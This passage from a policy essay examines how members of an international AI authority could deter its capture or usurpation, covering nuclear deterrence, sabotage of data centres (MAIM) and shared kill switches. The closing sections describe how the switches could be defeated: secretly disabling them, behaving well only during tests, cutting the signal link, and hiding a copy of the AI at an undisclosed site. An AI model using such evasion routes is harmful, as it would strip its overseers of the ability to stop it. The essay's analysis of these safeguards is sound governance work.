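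Better evidence could narrow this disagreement. Navies could test whether AI helps them find submarines whose crews know they are being hunted. Armed forces could record how long an AI-designed weapon takes to reach service and how long opponents take to counter it. Experiments could measure whether AI can reliably persuade trained officials to break procedure. For now, the evidence favours Fearon on a deliberate first strike, because an attacker must be nearly certain of success, while members need only a reasonable chance of retaliating. The evidence is much weaker on whether this would still hold after one side had progressed rapidly for several years.

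Even before the technology could defeat a member's deterrent, a member that wrongly believed its deterrent was about to fail might also give in, or put its forces on a dangerous level of alert. Fearon thinks leaders would seldom see enough advantage in a first strike to plan one outside a crisis. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first.

### From better AI to stronger armed forces

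Most members would have no nuclear weapons, so their safety would depend on how quickly the authority could turn better AI into military power. Even a brilliant design for a drone swarm is useless until someone builds the factories, solves thousands of production problems and trains an armed force to use the drones. Fearon stresses that people and organisations disagree about such decisions and withhold information from one another. Better AI does not remove those conflicts, although an authority with automated factories and few human staff might have fewer.

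Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also thinks superintelligence will emerge through many small steps, and much sooner in some fields than in others, so no single moment would offer a chance of absolute domination. Many advantages would take years to become useful, because scientists would have to validate discoveries and factories would have to make products. If he is right, members would have some warning. But he is describing competition between the United States and China, each with its own advanced AI. Members that had given up frontier AI could fall behind in every field, even if the authority advanced unevenly.

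Fearon guesses that AI would favour the defender in conventional war once both sides had it, since attackers have to cross ground under surveillance and fire. Cyber intrusions might also make both sides less willing to attack, because neither could be sure that its own systems would work. But he allows that an attacker might gain a large advantage for a time from an AI that could find every intrusion in the attacker's systems while disabling the enemy's communications. The 2020 fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh shows what can happen when only one side has adapted. Azerbaijan made heavy use of drones, Armenian forces had little defence against them, and Azerbaijan recovered much of the territory it had lost in the 1990s.

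An authority that could win any war might still choose not to fight one. *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney's paper on artificial superintelligence (ASI), distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage, with which a state would almost certainly achieve its aims, from an overwhelming one, with which it could do so while losing almost nothing. An authority whose advantage was merely decisive might lose trade and time by fighting. Its members would then be safe as long as the authority gained more from trading with them than from ruling them.

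### Whom nuclear weapons would protect

Only two of the nine founders of Forethought's project, the United States and Britain, have nuclear weapons, so if the United States captured the authority, Britain would be the only other founder with a nuclear deterrent. Britain usually has one missile submarine on patrol and draws its missiles from a pool that the United States maintains. It can fire them without American permission, but it would struggle to keep them in service for many years without American help.

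One submarine may be enough to deter an attack. In the earlier example, if the captor had a 90 per cent chance of finding the submarine, the remaining 10 per cent chance of retaliation would still deter an attack worth 10, but not one worth 500.

Of the other seven founders, New Zealand has no nuclear protector and the rest rely on the United States, which in this case would be the state threatening them. Britain or a nuclear state outside the project, such as France, could promise to protect them, but they might not believe the promise. In 1961 President de Gaulle asked President Kennedy whether the United States would sacrifice New York for Paris. Members could ask whether France would sacrifice Paris for Seoul, and the authority would ask the same question.

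Nuclear threats also work better against invasion than against small or gradual losses. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, and Ukraine occupied part of Russia's Kursk region in 2024, both without nuclear weapons of their own. Both correctly judged that their opponent would not use nuclear weapons over territory of that size. Fearon accepts that a state with better military AI might take marginal territory from a nuclear state.

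An authority might take over one regulatory decision after another rather than seek territory. Suppose a nuclear member would risk war to avoid losing 30 per cent of its independence at once, but not to avoid losing 5 per cent. (Nobody can measure independence this precisely.) An authority that took 5 per cent a year would have 30 per cent after six years, without taking any single step that the member would risk war over.

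The authority might also have no cities to threaten. If its leaders usurped power, a nuclear strike on its headquarters would kill people in the host country, which might be one of the states resisting them. Leaders without a homeland might care less about those deaths than a national government would. A state that captured the authority would have cities of its own, so nuclear deterrence would work much better against capture than against usurpation. Cutting off supplies would work better against usurpation.

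### Data centres as the exposed asset

Leaders without cities would still value their data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in 2025 that states could deter one another from racing to superintelligence because AI projects are easy to disrupt. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction. In Hendrycks and Khoja's restatement, the argument is roughly as follows:

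1. A state that was alone in having superintelligence could probably dominate all others, or might lose control of the AI and endanger everyone.
2. Its rivals could not trust a promise to use it peacefully.
3. The most likely route to such a lead is AI research that runs without people, which could leave rivals far behind.
4. Frontier AI needs large, visible data centres and fragile supply chains, so capable states could disrupt it.
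5. States would therefore threaten to disable a project that endangered them, and this would discourage others from attempting one.

Hendrycks and Khoja want states to make this threat more orderly by telling each other what they would not tolerate, responding in steps, sharing information and not hardening their data centres in ways that alarm others. They hope this approach would prevent a dangerous race for some years, until states could better verify what others were doing.

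Delaney estimates how likely this is to work, using China as the state that feels threatened. He gives about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to disempower it. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would do enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Together these give about a 25 per cent chance of success, even though each step is fairly likely. The figures are one analyst's judgement.

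MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, while MAIM relies on stopping a project before it succeeds. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, points out that a nuclear attack is unmistakable and the victim is very likely to respond, whereas AI progress is harder to recognize and the response to it is harder to predict. *Refining MAIM*, by MIRI's technical governance team, also finds that the proposal falls short of the established conditions for stable deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics should not judge pre-emption by the standards of retaliation. Pre-emption can work even if nobody knows who disrupted a project, since the developer still loses time and money.

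Critics also doubt that states could detect the danger in time. David Abecassis, for example, warns that automated AI research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years, and that better monitoring would let states set earlier limits. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise limit, since the United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has disabled its power grid. This example is weaker than it looks, because a rival can easily choose not to attack a power grid, while an AI developer might cross an unclear line just by continuing its ordinary work.

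The threat may also be too small to deter. A developer that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is disabled by a rival. Suppose a finished project would be worth 100 and costs 10 to attempt. Attempting it is worthwhile unless rivals have at least a 90 per cent chance of stopping it. If stopping it also meant inflicting another 50 of damage, a 60 per cent chance would be enough to deter the developer, but the risk of war would be greater.

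Mazarr thinks the worst feature of MAIM is the risk of starting a war by mistake, as each side watches the other obsessively for a moment that nobody could identify. He also doubts that the United States or China could disable hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that races to superintelligence would create these dangers anyway, and that agreed steps and better information would reduce them. They are probably right that the danger exists without MAIM, but no experience shows whether publicly preparing to disrupt a rival's AI makes war less likely.

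The threat would also weaken if developers spread their computing across many sites or protected it better. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this would take a great deal of time and effort, which would slow the project down. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives two reasons to doubt that the exposure would last: progress also comes from better algorithms and hardware, which MAIM would have difficulty stopping, and if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. A reader commenting on Delaney's essay calculates that if training became three times as efficient each year, a billion-dollar training run would cost about $4 million five years later. Rivals would find a project of that size much harder to notice.

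### When the data centres belong to a common institution

Critics and defenders of MAIM mostly have two rival states in mind. Some of these problems would be easier to solve if one side were an international authority, and others would be harder.

| Problem | Between rival states | Against an international authority |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting danger | Mostly through spying | Members sit on the board and host the sites, but its leaders may mislead them |
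| Agreeing on a limit | Each state decides for itself | The founders can write one into the charter |
| Who responds | The threatened state | Several members, each tempted to leave it to another |
| Risk of war | A strike hits a nuclear rival's homeland | Low if hosts act at home, high if a nuclear captor controls the sites |
| Who gains from a halt | Possibly the state that caused it | Possibly a country outside the authority |

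A charter could solve MAIM's problem of unclear limits by defining specific breaches, such as starting a large training run without a vote or excluding inspectors from a site. These acts are easier to observe than the point at which AI becomes dangerous, although the authority could still act just short of a breach.

A host government could also order a data centre on its own territory to close under domestic law, without attacking anyone. But if the United States had captured the authority, other members trying to stop the half of the sites on American territory would face all the dangers of confronting a nuclear superpower. MAIM would then work no better for them than it does for China.

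Members would have no frontier projects of their own, so they could not be trying to overtake the authority by halting it. Between two rivals, a state that disrupts the other's AI while developing its own looks like an aggressor. Delaney suggests that the United States would be more willing to accept a slowdown if China also agreed to restrain its AI. The members would already have given up frontier AI, which might reassure an authority worried about their motives. They would still hesitate to halt the authority if a country outside the treaty was close behind and could take the lead.

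Vulnerability would be less mutual between the authority and its members than between two rival states. Rival states can each threaten the other's AI, but under a monopoly only the authority has frontier AI to lose. The members would be vulnerable through their banks, power grids and armed forces, and the authority would become more able to harm them as its AI improved. If it moved its computing to safer places, the members would also be less able to harm it.

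Mazarr would rather have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI, and each protect its own by hiding, dispersing and hardening it. He compares this to the secure retaliatory forces that kept the nuclear peace. Frelinger and Mueller also want a more resilient American AI industry. Such protection could calm two rivals, since each would still have its AI after an attack. If only the authority had frontier AI, protecting it would mainly remove the members' best means of checking the authority. Members would still benefit from protecting their own essential services.

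Delaney's suggestions for supporters of MAIM, by contrast, include building data centres in remote places, away from critical military and civilian infrastructure, so that disabling one would kill fewer people, and not seeking the highest level of cybersecurity. The second suggestion suits an AI authority badly, because weak security that let members interrupt its AI might also let a criminal or an excluded state steal the model weights. The founders would need a way to stop the AI that did not also make it easier to steal.

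### Shutdown switches as hostages

Rulers once exchanged hostages, often their own children, to show that they would keep a treaty. An authority could similarly give its members the power to stop its AI. In Forethought's plan, the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches in the data centres, mainly so that the United States could not take over the project after creating AGI. Forethought leaves open whether one founder could use the switches alone, and its draft treaty does not mention them.

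States have deliberately stayed vulnerable to each other before. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two missile-defence sites each, later reduced to one, partly because each feared that the other might strike first if it had a good defence. The treaty lasted 30 years and ended lawfully after the United States gave six months' notice. Six months would be a long time for members to wait if the authority's AI were improving quickly.

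The founders would first have to decide how many of them must agree to a shutdown. The table illustrates this for nine founders who decide independently. Each has a 70 per cent chance of agreeing to a shutdown in a real emergency, and a 2 per cent chance in an ordinary year of trying to use the switch wrongly, through panic, error or blackmail. The last column shows how many of the other eight founders a captor would have to win over to prevent a shutdown.

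| Founders needed | Shutdown in a real emergency | Wrongful shutdown in a year | Founders a captor must win over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 99.9% | 17% | 8 |
| 3 | 99.6% | 0.06% | 6 |
| 6 | 73% | Almost 0% | 3 |
| 9 | 4% | Almost 0% | None |

If one founder seized control, it would not vote to shut down its own AI. The other eight would have a 99 per cent chance of casting at least three votes for a shutdown, but only a 55 per cent chance of casting at least six. Requiring three votes therefore looks much better than requiring one or six, although the advantage depends on the founders judging independently. A false report that reached all of them could cause a wrongful shutdown, and a single threat could deter all of them from a justified one.

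Poland's parliament shows the risk of letting one member stop everything. From 1652, any deputy could end a session and cancel its decisions by objecting. Foreign powers paid deputies to do this, and the practice left the state too weak to reform its army or finances for much of the following century. A founder with sole control of a switch could likewise demand favours for not using it, or accept payment from the authority's enemies to use it.

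The founders could limit the damage by making a shutdown temporary. For example, three founders might be allowed to stop one site for three days, but six would have to agree to extend the halt or stop every site. If hospitals relied on the authority's AI, the switch could stop training and research first while older models kept running. But an authority planning to seize power might already have the AI it needed, so stopping only training could be too late.

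Whether the switch would work depends mostly on who controls the building that houses it. In December 1960, members of a US congressional committee visited NATO bases and found allied aircraft carrying American nuclear bombs. American law gave the United States control of the weapons, but at one base the only physical barrier was a sentry with a rifle. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for nuclear weapons in Europe. If only guards protected the authority's switches, a host state could remove the guards within an hour.

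Switches that need a signal to stop the AI would also fail if the captor cut the connection. The founders could reverse the design, so that the chips stopped unless enough founders renewed their approval every week. A captor that cut the connection would then halt its own AI, although it would have up to a week to disable the mechanism. Requiring approval every hour would leave it far less time, but a broken undersea cable could then stop essential services around the world. Neither design would be safe from a captor that could alter the chips.

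The authority might also try to disable the switches secretly, so members would need to test them. Suppose it had disabled the switches at 8 of 40 data centres. Inspectors who tested 4 sites at random each month would have about a 61 per cent chance of finding a disabled site in the first month and a 94 per cent chance within three months. If any site that failed a test had to stay closed until inspectors approved the repair, the authority would have a reason to maintain the switches.

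The tests would have to be hard for the authority to recognise. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted. American regulators exposed this in 2015, after years of sales. An authority with superior AI might similarly let the switches work during tests and ignore them in a crisis. Inspectors could respond by shutting down whole sites without warning, but each shutdown would interrupt services that members were paying for.

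Inspectors also cannot test a switch at a data centre they do not know about. If the authority kept a copy of its AI and a tenth of its compute at a hidden site, shutting down every known site would not stop it. At the rate assumed earlier, with software becoming three times as efficient each year, the authority could make up for the lost compute in about two years. Members would need to use that time to find the hidden site.

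If members expected the switches to stop working soon, they might feel they had to use them at once. A failed inspection could then turn a maintenance dispute into an attempt to shut the authority down, even if its leaders had only neglected the equipment. The founders could reduce this pressure by replacing switches at fixed intervals and keeping several independent kinds at each site, so that one failure would not leave members defenceless.
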